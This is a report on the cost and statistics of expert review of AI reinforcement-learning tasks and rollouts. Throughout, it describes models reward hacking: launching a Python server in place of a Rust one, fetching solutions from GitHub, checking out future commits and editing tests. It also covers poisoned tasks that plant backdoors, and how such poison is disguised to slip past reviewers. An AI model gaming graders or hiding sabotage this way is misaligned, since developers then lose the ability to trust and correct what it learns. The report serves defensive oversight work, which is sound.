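# Expert review of AI training environments: what it costs and how tiered screening stretches the budget

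## What is reviewed, and the arithmetic of a random check

Developers train large language models in two broad stages. A model first learns to predict text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The task collections used in this second stage are now too large for people to read in full. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) drew on 2.2 million tasks to train their model, even though they place it below the frontier. Mistakes in a task, or traps that somebody planted there, directly affect what the model learns. In expert review, skilled people look for bad tasks by reading the tasks themselves or the records of what a model did with them.

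Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI and found that it has no settled vocabulary, but the parts are clear enough to define. An environment is the software setting in which the model acts, such as a container (an isolated, disposable computer system) with a code repository and tools inside. A task is one instruction in an environment, together with a grader. The grader is the tests, script or judging model that scores an attempt, and the score is called the reward. A rollout is one complete attempt, and a transcript is its written record.

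### One coding task, from instruction to update

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems for testing models, in the same format as many training collections. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one of its problems, which concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The instruction is a user's complaint that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are a programmer's notes declaring that a value is, say, a string. The container holds the repository from before the fix. The grader is a set of tests hidden from the model. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others already pass and must keep passing.

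In a rollout, the model reads files, runs commands, edits the code and stops. Then the tests run, and the reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. The training software repeats this on the same task, often eight times, and compares the results. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that gives each rollout an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average for the group of rollouts, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two rollouts of eight pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update makes the model's choices in the two passing rollouts more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

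This calculation uses only the reward. If one passing rollout repaired pyreverse and the other made the tests pass without repairing it, both get +1.73. Earning a high reward without doing what the task intended is called reward hacking, and Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that training reinforces it like any other success. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which learning to reward hack made a model far more prone to deception and to sabotage of safety research, so the harm may extend beyond coding tasks.

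### Reading the task and reading the rollouts

An expert can read the task before training starts, or read rollouts during training or after it. These catch different things.

Reading the task means comparing the instruction, the grader and a known good solution. It happens before the developer uses any computing time on the task, and it can explain failures that would otherwise be attributed to difficulty. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used two families of language models to audit SWE-Gym, a public training collection. It counted a test as faulty only if a reasonable alternative fix failed it when run. In its sample of original tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight tries had a test that fails correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. Eight failed tries alone therefore don't show whether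 a task is hard or impossible. On one task, adding a single sentence to the instruction raised the model's passes from zero to seven.

Rollouts show what the model does with the task, which may be something nobody foresaw. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before launch, but wrote that "the real test came during training". Using the rollouts, they made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories and found 60 environments that gave away some form of the reference answer. One task asked for a database server written from scratch in Rust. In one rollout, the model wrote a Rust program that only started a Python server, and the sandbox meant to prevent this had never engaged. After the team removed the published solutions from the version history of another collection, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the repository or the solution from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored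 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

By the time reviewers read rollouts, though, the update may already have reinforced the behavior in them. Rollouts also show only what one model tried. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models write patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference fix. An older model managed this on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and a newer one on 57.8%, with the tests unchanged. A clean set of transcripts from one model is therefore weak evidence that a newer model won't exploit the same tests.

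### Accidental faults and poisoned tasks

The pyreverse task is faulty because its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the instruction. A programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails. Either the test is too strict or the instruction is too vague, and changing either one would fix the task. Tests can also check work that the instruction didn't request. OpenAI describes a mathematics-library task whose tests check three bug fixes, while the instruction mentions only one.

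Tests can also be too lenient, in which case they reward wrong code. Zhang and colleagues show a patch to the data library pandas that passes every original test while ignoring one of a function's options. When tests are too strict and reject every reasonable fix, the task only wastes computing time. If they reject some and accept others, the model learns to guess details that the instruction left out.

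Such faults are common. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but a strong model had often failed these tasks, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark are broken. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks had at least one test that fails correct fixes.

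Estimates of leniency vary more, partly because researchers count different things. Zhang and colleagues judged 26% of 1,854 distinct passing patches to be wrong. Among 873 successful rollouts from another training set, Rajan put the share of wrong fixes at 6.9%, with an upper bound of 19.4%. Leniency also seems harder to fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) lists 141 tasks whose tests required something unstated, of which 119 were repairable. It also lists 34 tasks with insufficient tests, of which the maintainers repaired one and discarded the rest.

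A poisoned task is one that someone has deliberately altered so that training on it instils unwanted behaviour. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned items to sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science and coding tasks. The resulting models performed normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, when their safety performance fell by 73% on average. The attack did not change the grader, so a reviewer who checked only the tests would have found nothing wrong. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that an ordinary website owner lacks the access needed to plant such items. Suppliers do have that access, and Barber and Denain describe a growing trade in which AI developers buy environments and tasks from outside firms. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) lists poisoned environments as one of three realistic threats to agent training,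 and reports that four guardrail models and one defence based on inspecting a model's weights failed to stop the attacks.

These are laboratory demonstrations. Most of the public evidence on bad tasks concerns accidents, because anyone can download a benchmark, run an alternative fix and see whether it passes, whereas nobody has a known population of real poisoned tasks to count. Figures on reading time should carry over fairly well from accidents to sabotage, because the expert opens the same container and reads the same files. Catch rates should carry over less well, because a correct fix that fails is a visible symptom, and an attacker will take care to leave none. The frequency of accidents is no guide to the frequency of sabotage. Guo and colleagues report that 200 corrupted items suffice regardless of the size of the training set. If that held far beyond the sizes they tried, an attacker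 would need to corrupt only 0.1% of a collection of 200,000.

### Four measures of a screen

A screen is a cheap check, by script or by model, that flags items for closer reading. Four proportions describe how it performs, and medicine has used them for decades. Take 100,000 tasks of which 100 are bad, and an invented screen with these results:

| | Bad tasks | Good tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
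| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all tasks that are bad, here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of bad tasks that the screen flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of good tasks that the screen flags, here 4,995 of 99,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are bad, here 90 of 5,085, or 1.8%. An expert who works through the flagged tasks will read about 56 for each bad one.

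Precision is that low because bad tasks are rare. With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, precision equals *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). At a prevalence of 10%, the same screen has a precision of 67%. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, treat sensitivity and the false positive rate as roughly stable properties of a test, while precision changes with prevalence. That stability is doubtful when the kind of fault changes, so a sensitivity measured on accidental faults should be checked before it is used in a calculation about poisoned tasks.

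A screen can also reach high sensitivity by flagging most cases. In Monaghan and colleagues' prostate-cancer example, a blood-test threshold caught 98% of the significant cancers, but it flagged 1,889 of 2,162 men. A screen like that would save an expert little reading.

### The chance that a random check finds anything

Now suppose there is no screen, and experts read tasks drawn at random. Each draw has probability *p* of being bad and 1 − *p* of being good. The chance that *n* independent draws are all good is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one is bad, the detection probability, is

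1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000 this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. People tend to expect something nearer certainty, since a thousand draws at one in a thousand should contain one bad task. They do contain one on average, but some samples hold two or three and more than a third hold none. To reach 95% takes 2,995 reviews. (The formula treats the draws as independent. Drawing without replacement from 100,000 tasks gives 63.4% instead of 63.2%, so the difference rarely matters until the sample is a sizeable part of the collection.)

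Reviewers also miss things. OpenAI had three experts independently review every problem before it went into SWE-bench Verified, and the later audit still turned up all those faults. If a reviewer recognises a bad task with probability *r*, a random review produces a catch only when the task is bad and the reviewer sees it, which has probability *rp*. The formula becomes

1 − (1 − *rp*)^*n*

If a reviewer catches half of the bad tasks, the 63% chance falls to 39%, and reaching 95% takes 5,990 reviews. The same arithmetic applies to animal-health surveillance. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* considers a sheep disease with a prevalence of 0.65 per thousand. After 1,933 tests, the chance of finding no cases is 30% with a perfect test and 53% with a test that catches half of cases.

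The formula assumes that misses are independent, which is optimistic when the reviewers are looking for sabotage. Suppose *r* = 50% means that every reviewer recognises the same half of the possible disguises and none recognises the other half. If an attacker uses one disguise throughout, the chance of a catch in 1,000 reviews is half of 63%, or about 32%, and further reviews cannot raise it above 50%.

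Sampling many tasks from a few repositories gives the expert less code to learn, but each additional task adds less information because tasks from the same repository resemble each other. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the number of animals taken from each herd and *ρ* measures how alike herd-mates are. With 20 animals per herd and *ρ* = 0.09, a value reported for brucellosis in cattle, the required sample is 2.7 times as large. The correction was designed for estimating rates, so it is only a rough guide for detection, but with the same *ρ* it suggests that 1,000 tasks taken 20 per repository would provide about as much information as 370 independent ones.

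Even when reviewers find no bad tasks in a random sample, the result gives an upper limit on how common bad tasks are. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* uses the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on prevalence at 3/*n* after *n* clean results. If reviewers who catch every bad task find none in a sample of 1,000, the limit is 0.3%, or 300 bad tasks in a collection of 100,000. If they catch only half of the bad tasks they review, the limit is about 600.

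This arithmetic matters most for rare faults. At the 55% that Zhang and colleagues measured for over-strict tests, ten random reviews are nearly certain to hit one, and the remaining work is to find and repair the others. When only one task in a thousand is bad, even a single catch is useful because it gives the developer reason to look for more. The chance of that catch depends on *n*, on *r*, and on how common bad tasks are in the pile the reviewer draws from. That pile can be a part of the collection, such as the flagged pile in the table above, where bad tasks are about 18 times as common. Anyone planning a review therefore has to decide how many reviews the budget can pay for and which items should get them.

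## How many expert hours it takes to vet one task

The number of tasks a budget can cover depends on what the reviewer does with each one. Reading the instruction and tests of a small coding task takes 20 to 40 minutes. A full review, in which the reviewer also runs the task, tries to cheat it, looks at a few rollouts and gets a second opinion, takes roughly three to six hours. It takes about 15 to 40 hours for a hard coding task and perhaps 25 to 70 for a research task. Only some of the steps in these totals have published timings, and the rest are estimates.

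The most useful timings come from *SPICE* (2025), in which Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues tried to repeat OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench on 840 SWE-Gym tasks. Two of the team's seven software engineering researchers read each task, typically for 20 to 40 minutes each. A reader who moved to an unfamiliar repository often needed up to two more hours to learn it. The team spent about 882 person-hours in total, or 63 minutes per task for both readers combined. Tasks without a large repository can go faster. For *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of tool-use tasks, five reviewers spent 800 hours on 2,610 generated candidates, or 18 minutes per candidate.

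Bhatia and colleagues had readers rate only the clarity of the instruction and the fairness of the tests. A full vetting adds several checks that involve running the task.

### From the instruction to the second opinion

The reviewer first reads only the instruction and writes down what a correct solution must do and which choices the instruction leaves open. Someone who reads the fix first tends to find its details obvious, even those the instruction never mentions, such as the `get_annotation` name in the pyreverse task. But OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told its 2024 reviewers to open the pull request (the proposed code change, which contains the fix) before they rated the issue text.

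A blind attempt is a stronger check than a written list of requirements. *Quality Assurance*, a guide from METR, a research group that tests AI agents, says the tester must not be the task's author, gets only the prompt and tools that a model would have, and works against a timer. Two people did this for every task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer-use tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, so two attempts take a little over three hours. For tasks too long to test in full, METR accepts a shorter version in which the tester reads the instruction, explores the container, describes an approach and works with hints. A blind attempt matters most when no model passes the task. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is acceptable only if another person has solved the task blind.

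Next, the reviewer builds the container and checks whether its dependencies have fixed versions, whether the model can reach the network, and whether the repository's history contains the fix. A researcher told Barber and Denain that models cheat by checking out future commits. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks network access for its own runs of the benchmark. Zarov and colleagues cleaned the history, but their model still fetched solutions from GitHub. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, in some cases because the tests need the network. These checks probably take 20 minutes to an hour for a simple task and could take three hours for one with several connected services.

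The reviewer then runs the reference solution, which should earn full reward, and submits the unchanged repository, which should earn none. Running the reference several times also shows whether the test results are consistent. METR recommends scoring an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best available. The partly correct one matters when the grader gives partial credit. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which each task's author writes four solutions aimed at different scores between 0 and 100%. Running an existing reference on a simple task takes only a few minutes of attention, but writing the extra solutions for a hard task takes longer.

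The reviewer compares the tests with the instruction in both directions. For each thing the tests check, the reviewer looks for the sentence in the instruction that requires it. OpenAI warned its reviewers about tests that check for function names, variable names or error messages that appear only in the fix. For each requirement in the instruction, the reviewer then looks for a test that would fail if a solution ignored it. OpenAI's 2024 form had no separate question for this second check, so reviewers could report lenient tests only under "other issues".

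A simple task may have a few dozen lines of new tests, but a hard one can have hundreds, and research on code inspection helps estimate how long they take to review. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) derives a rate of 100 to 200 lines an hour from common inspection rules. It also cites a study in which reviewers found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, and in 0.6% when they read 200. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) reports a similar pattern in industrial projects. At an avionics company, developers' personal reviews covered about 700 lines an hour and removed 14% of defects, while peer inspections covered about 214 lines an hour and removed 68%. At a second company, reviews removed 25% of defects at 332 lines an hour and 65% at 64. Different people did the fast and slow reading, so speed may not explain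 the whole gap. At 100 to 200 lines an hour, a 500-line grader takes two and a half to five hours to review.

After that, the reviewer tries to earn the reward without doing the work, by obvious means such as editing the tests, hard-coding the expected outputs or searching the container for the answer. Lu and colleagues call this a "hack report". The task's author plays a lazy or adversarial programmer and submits deliberately wrong solutions. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the grader accepts it. A coding agent then looks for further exploits. Half an hour to an hour seems reasonable for a simple task and two to six hours for a hard one, though a founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

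A reviewer can tell from a few rollouts whether high scores were earned and whether low scores were the model's fault. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, gives an example of an undeserved low score. The task required the model to push its work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository, pushed to the main branch of that copy, and scored zero because the grader checked only the original. A reviewer who reads only the tests would probably miss this problem.

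High scores need scrutiny too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the underlying projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and recorded whether their main objection was broken functionality, damage to other code or poor style. Someone vetting a training task needs to make the same distinction, because a patch with poor style may still deserve its reward. The three professional annotators for *SWE-Cycle* (2026) averaged one case an hour when they checked an automated verdict against the issue, the reference patch, the model's patch and the execution logs. Reading a whole rollout can take much longer.

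Finally, a second person reviews the task, and the two settle their differences, which are large. Bhatia and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Their weekly scores on test fairness ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, and OpenAI's reviewers scored 0.41. Bhatia and colleagues estimate that a moderator would have added 25% to their hours. To save time, the second person can repeat the reading but skip the runs.

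| Step | Simple coding task (hours) | Hard coding task (hours) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent view of success | 0.1–0.2 | 1–8 | Simple: part of Bhatia and colleagues' 20–40 minutes. Hard: estimate, from a shortened check to a full day's blind attempt |
| Container, network, history | 0.3–1 | 1–3 | Estimate |
| Reference and empty solutions | 0.1–0.3 | 0.5–1 | Estimate |
| Tests against instruction | 0.2–0.5 | 2.5–5 | Simple: rest of the 20–40 minutes. Hard: published inspection rates, assuming 500 lines |
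| Reward without real work | 0.5–1 | 2–6 | Estimate |
| Rollouts (two for simple, four for hard) | 1–2 | 4–8 | One an hour in *SWE-Cycle*; half an hour and two hours are estimates |
| Second review and settlement | 0.5–1 | 4–8 | Simple: Bhatia and colleagues, with a moderator. Hard: estimate |
| Total | 2.7–6 | 15–39 | |

The totals for hard tasks fit what two companies report about building such tasks. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers spent more than 40 hours building and reviewing each FrontierCode task. At Mechanize, a task takes about a week from idea to submission, and quality assurance is usually the longest phase.

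The table leaves out the time needed to learn a repository. If two reviewers each need two hours for this, a simple task that is the only one from its repository takes 6.7 to 10 hours. With 20 tasks per repository, each takes 2.9 to 6.2 hours. But under the clustering correction borrowed from cattle herds, 1,000 such tasks provide only as much information as about 370 independent ones, which raises the time to about 8 to 17 hours per independent task. Spreading the sample over many repositories therefore takes less reviewer time for the same information, at least if coding tasks cluster within repositories as much as brucellosis does within herds.

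### What a research task adds

In a research task, the model might have to train a small classifier to at least 80% accuracy. Running the reference solution means training a classifier, and two runs of the same code rarely give the same score. Suppose the reference solution averages 81% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. It will miss the threshold in about 16% of runs, so a reviewer who runs it once may reject a sound task. Estimating its average to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 16 runs.

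Noise also lets a model earn reward by luck. A weaker solution that averages 78% passes 2.3% of the time, but a model that can submit 20 runs and keep the best has a 37% chance of passing at least once. The reviewer therefore has to check how many submissions the grader allows, and also whether the model can access the test data.

Most of this extra time is machine time. If each run takes two hours, 16 runs take 32 machine-hours but perhaps only an hour or two of an expert's attention. METR has its testers pause the timer while a long program runs, and a budget for expert hours should likewise leave out waiting time. The delay is a bigger problem, because each repair to the grader may require another round of runs.

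Suitable reviewers are also harder to find. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, sought a specialist from a closely related field to review every task. It recruited reviewers from among the people who had submitted tasks, met each new reviewer individually and checked the quality of their first review. It accepted 56 of 182 submissions. For *EarthVerse* (2026), which covers Earth science, twenty undergraduates and six experts with doctorates spent an average of more than 50 hours each, or over 1,300 hours in total. The undergraduates checked sources, reran the task packages and verified calculations, while the experts set the scientific questions and approved the scoring. A developer could save specialist hours by dividing the work this way.

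Blind attempts are expensive at this level. METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks in its HCAST collection, and recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that METR kept 286 of about 460 attempts after dropping failures, rule violations and attempts at tasks it wasn't using. One of the paper's authors wrote in the discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR had spent over $150,000 on such attempts. Across the paper's 170 tasks, that is close to $900 each, not counting the bounties for writing tasks or the cost of the recording system. METR used the attempts to measure how long the tasks take people, but attempts made for vetting need the same labour.

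Vetting a research task might take 25 to 69 expert hours, which is the figure for a hard coding task plus 10 to 30 hours for reruns, checks for leaked data and longer blind attempts. This range is less certain than the others because no project has published a breakdown for research tasks.

### What careful reviewers missed

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three developers assigned to each. The developers first had to pass a test that OpenAI's engineers built from 50 problems the engineers had labelled. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a problem, and it removed 68.3% of them. Bhatia and colleagues estimate that the review took 2,265 hours and cost more than $170,000, assuming 20 minutes per reading and counting a moderator as a fourth reader. They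 credit the 20 minutes to OpenAI, though OpenAI's announcement gives no review time.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit, which found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 surviving problems, was more thorough. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. At 20 to 40 minutes per review, each problem took at least two to four hours before the second check. More than half of the faulty problems (35.5% of the 138) had tests that were too strict about implementation details. The first reviewers had missed many cases of this fault, even though the 2024 instructions described it at greater length than any other.

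The first review removed about 1,160 problems and let through at least 82 faulty ones, so its panels of three caught at most 93% of the faulty problems. If the reviewers' misses were independent, each reviewer alone caught at most about 60%. These limits assume that both reviews applied the same standard. The true figures are probably lower, because OpenAI says that its filter also removed sound problems, and nobody gave the other 362 surviving problems the same scrutiny. Therefore, 50% is a more sensible starting value for *r* in the detection formula than 90%, even for honest mistakes.

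Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which a model works through a command line, broke after they were reviewed. Merrill and Shaw (2025) say in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that every task in version 2.0 received "substantial manual and LM-assisted verification". In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine of them had broken because software or websites outside the container changed after the team built the benchmark. The original reviewers could have noticed that these tasks relied on the internet, but they couldn't have found the faults because the changes happened later.

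The other 19 are fairer evidence against the review. Eight of them allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably, and the rest had instructions that didn't match their tests. In one, the instruction asked for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests expected Spark SQL. A reviewer should catch a mismatch like that just by comparing the tests with the instruction. Resource problems may appear only after repeated runs, or when a newer model tries an approach the task's author never considered.

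Many of the repairs started with reports from users, and one outside company, Z.AI, contributed to 11 of them. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the tasks with automated checks and a judging model that can run continuously. They found that 28.8% of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in failed attempts at the repaired tasks had gone into work that the repaired graders accept. A vetting result can therefore go out of date, and rerunning the reference solution shortly before training is an easy way to catch tasks that have broken since the review.

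### What the hours cost

The cost of vetting a task is

hours per reviewer × number of reviewers × hourly rate + rework

Bhatia and colleagues use the same formula without the last term. For 1,000 tasks, with four people each spending 20 minutes per task at $75 an hour, they get $100,000, or $100 per task, which pays only for reading. The rework cost per task is the share of tasks that need repair, times the hours it takes to repair and recheck one, times the hourly rate. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of SWE-Gym tasks had a test that fails correct fixes, so half is a reasonable share to plan for.

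Pay varies with expertise. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, advertised an average rate of $90 an hour in November 2026. Fortune (2026) had reported an average of $86 in January, and up to $150 for finance experts. Around the same time, Mercor offered $70 to $110 to software engineers experienced with coding agents and $100 to $200 to emergency physicians. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of about $31 for all AI trainers, but that includes basic labelling work. The prices below use $90 for coding tasks and assume $150 for research tasks.

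| | Simple coding task | Hard coding task | Research task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, all reviewers | 2.7–6 | 15–39 | 25–69 |
| Rework hours (half of tasks, at 2, 6 and 10 hours) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Hourly rate | $90 | $90 | $150 |
| Cost per task | $330–$630 | $1,600–$3,800 | $4,500–$11,100 |

These prices leave out management, recruitment and computing time, but fully vetting a cheap task can still cost more than buying it. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare.

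Suppliers do some of this vetting before they sell. Turing's *Building a hard-tier RL task suite for real-world codebase exploration* describes an order of more than 1,000 tasks, each of which passed through a trainer, a reviewer, a calibrator and an auditor. A buyer who trusts such a process can check less for honest mistakes, but the process is less reassuring about sabotage, because a saboteur might work for the supplier.

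### Why hidden poison takes longer to find

An honest mistake usually shows up as a mismatch between the instruction and the tests. An attacker can make sure that the two match, that the reference solution passes and that the empty one fails, so a poisoned task can get through most of the procedure above.

The reviewer therefore has to read whatever the model can see or run, including project code, data files, build scripts and installed packages. At 100 to 200 lines an hour, reading 10,000 lines of project code takes 50 to 100 hours. If the reviewer trusts the public repository, comparing the files with it at the same commit can remove most of that work. If 1,000 lines remain, they add 5 to 10 hours, bringing a simple task to between 8 and 16 hours and about $700 to $1,400 before rework. One person also can't do this in a single sitting. A study of code reviews published by CMCrossroads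 recommends about 200 lines per review and 400 at most, because reviewers find fewer defects as the amount of code grows.

Reviewers also need different instructions. According to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), only about 1% of comments in ordinary code review concern security. A reviewer with a form about clear instructions and fair tests is unlikely to question an odd phrase in a harmless-looking prompt. Such a phrase may become suspicious only when it turns up in 200 tasks, so somebody also has to compare tasks, which the per-task hours above don't include.

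It is also hard to know when to stop searching for poison. With an honest mistake, the reviewer can stop once the failed test is explained, but a search for poison that finds nothing might mean that the task is clean or that the disguise worked. The published inspection figures don't help tell these apart. The 68% yield Nichols reports at the avionics company is for ordinary defects, which nobody had tried to hide.

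## How many expert hours it takes to read one long rollout

At ordinary reading speed, reading all of a 100,000-token rollout takes about 5 hours, and a 500,000-token one takes about 26. The vetting estimates allow half an hour to two hours per rollout, which is enough to read only a small part of a long one. A reviewer who lets a search tool or a model choose which passages to read can save more than half of the full reading time, but will miss some kinds of misconduct.

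### From tokens to hours

A common rule of thumb puts English prose at 0.75 words per token, so 100,000 tokens make about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, pooled 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Reading time in hours is therefore

tokens × 0.75 / (238 × 60)

or about one hour for every 19,000 tokens. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so 100,000 tokens take most people between 4.2 and 7.1 hours.

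A real rollout can take less time because much of it is code, logs and repeated text. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split file paths and variable names into several pieces, so code and logs have fewer words per token. A model may also print the same file five times, but a reviewer needs to read it only once. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, collected 1,243 failed attempts by models to answer hard questions through web searches. The average attempt had 65,100 tokens, including 49,100 returned by tools and 15,300 of the model's reasoning. Reading everything would take 3.4 hours, and reading only the reasoning would take 48 minutes. But a reviewer needs the tool output to check the reasoning, so they can skim it but shouldn't leave it out. An older estimate cited by Brysbaert puts scanning for a particular word at 650 words a minute, which would cut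 the time for 100,000 tokens to 1.9 hours.

Other parts of a rollout take much longer to review than prose. At the inspection rates of 100 to 200 lines an hour, and assuming ten tokens per line, a reviewer checks new code 10 to 20 times more slowly than the formula assumes. Checking a model's claims also takes time. If a model reports that its program runs 30% faster, the reviewer has to rerun the program to confirm it. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, looked up the 46 references in a paper that a model wrote during a research test. They found no match for 18 of them in any of three registries, so someone would have to search for each of those by hand.

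Review can take far longer than the runs themselves. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use runs, people recorded 166 hours of runs. The three review passes took about 2,680 hours, although the reviewers were checking the tasks as well as the runs.

### How long rollouts are now

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu of Mechanize estimated that the average rollout on a frontier training task was around 100,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for SWE-bench Verified. They forecast about 500,000 tokens within a year by extending Epoch AI's estimate that rollout lengths grow fivefold annually.

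The rollout lengths published in 2026 are well below that forecast, and most come from open-weight models. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median of 36,000 tokens for coding rollouts by small models. Liang and colleagues' averages range from 24,000 to 118,000 tokens, depending on the model. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a coding training run in which the model took about 60 turns per rollout, where a turn is one message from the model and the tool output that follows. At roughly 1,800 tokens per turn, as in Liang and colleagues' data, such a rollout would be about 107,000 tokens long.

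Developers now allow much longer rollouts than these averages. A model's context window is the amount of text it can work with at once. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to continue after the window fills up. The model writes a summary of its work so far, then continues from the summary and its last few turns. It can do this three times, so a model with an 80,000-token window can produce a rollout of up to 320,000 tokens. The developers of GLM-5.2, a large open model, used this method in its training. *Kimi K3* has a window of a million tokens, and a rollout that filled it would take an expert 53 hours to read.

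In Pilditch and colleagues' research test, one attempt at one task generated 13 million tokens. Reading them all would take about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks.

Based on these figures, the developer could plan for about 100,000 tokens per rollout on an ordinary coding task and 300,000 to 500,000 on a long one until it has measured its own average. Frontier models may well produce longer rollouts than the open models in these studies.

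The measurement should count the text in the transcript, because billing records can greatly overstate its length. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) recorded an average of 1.46 million input tokens per run when a coding model worked on 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All but 28,000 of these were earlier text that the software resent to the model at each step. Adding the 18,000 tokens that the model wrote gives a reviewer about 46,000 tokens to read. That takes 2.4 hours, while a budget based on the billed total would allow 78 hours.

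### Four ways to read

A coding rollout of 300,000 tokens, in 150 turns of 2,000 tokens each, would take 15.8 hours to read in full, or two long working days. A full reading gives the reviewer the best chance of noticing something unexpected, but only if the transcript is complete. In Pilditch and colleagues' test, 89% of the tokens came from sub-agents, which are additional copies of a model that do work for the main one. A reviewer who had only the main model's log would miss most of what happened. If a rollout contains summaries, the reviewer also needs the original text, because a summary may omit the step that matters. Some models' reasoning is hidden entirely, which is why Liang and colleagues used only open-weight models.

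A quicker method is to start from the final change and work backwards. The reviewer reads the submitted code and traces each suspicious part to the turn that produced it. Stopping after the last third of the rollout takes 5.3 hours and saves two-thirds of the time. This works well for misconduct that remains in the result, such as an edited test, a hard-coded answer or the Rust program that only started a Python server, but badly when the model leaves a good patch after rewriting a solution copied from GitHub or reading private files along the way. It also misses many honest mistakes, since Liang and colleagues' annotators found only 45.9% of the decisive errors in the last third.

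Searching for keywords or events takes the reviewer straight to particular turns. Inspect Scout, an open-source library that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs, supports both. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) used it in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* to look for refusals in a hacking test by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but models also refused in many other words. Events are more dependable than keywords, because a log records a network request or a "permission denied" error however the model describes it. Neither search would catch a function that returns the expected answer whenever it recognises a test's input, because that is ordinary code. A model can also hide a network request inside a script with a harmless name.

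The time saved depends on the number of search hits. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns before and after a moment of interest. In the 300,000-token rollout, those turns total 22,000 tokens per hit and take 1.2 hours to read. Three hits take 3.5 hours, but 14 evenly spaced hits would cover the whole rollout. A broad search for words like "test" therefore saves no time unless the reviewer discards most hits at a glance.

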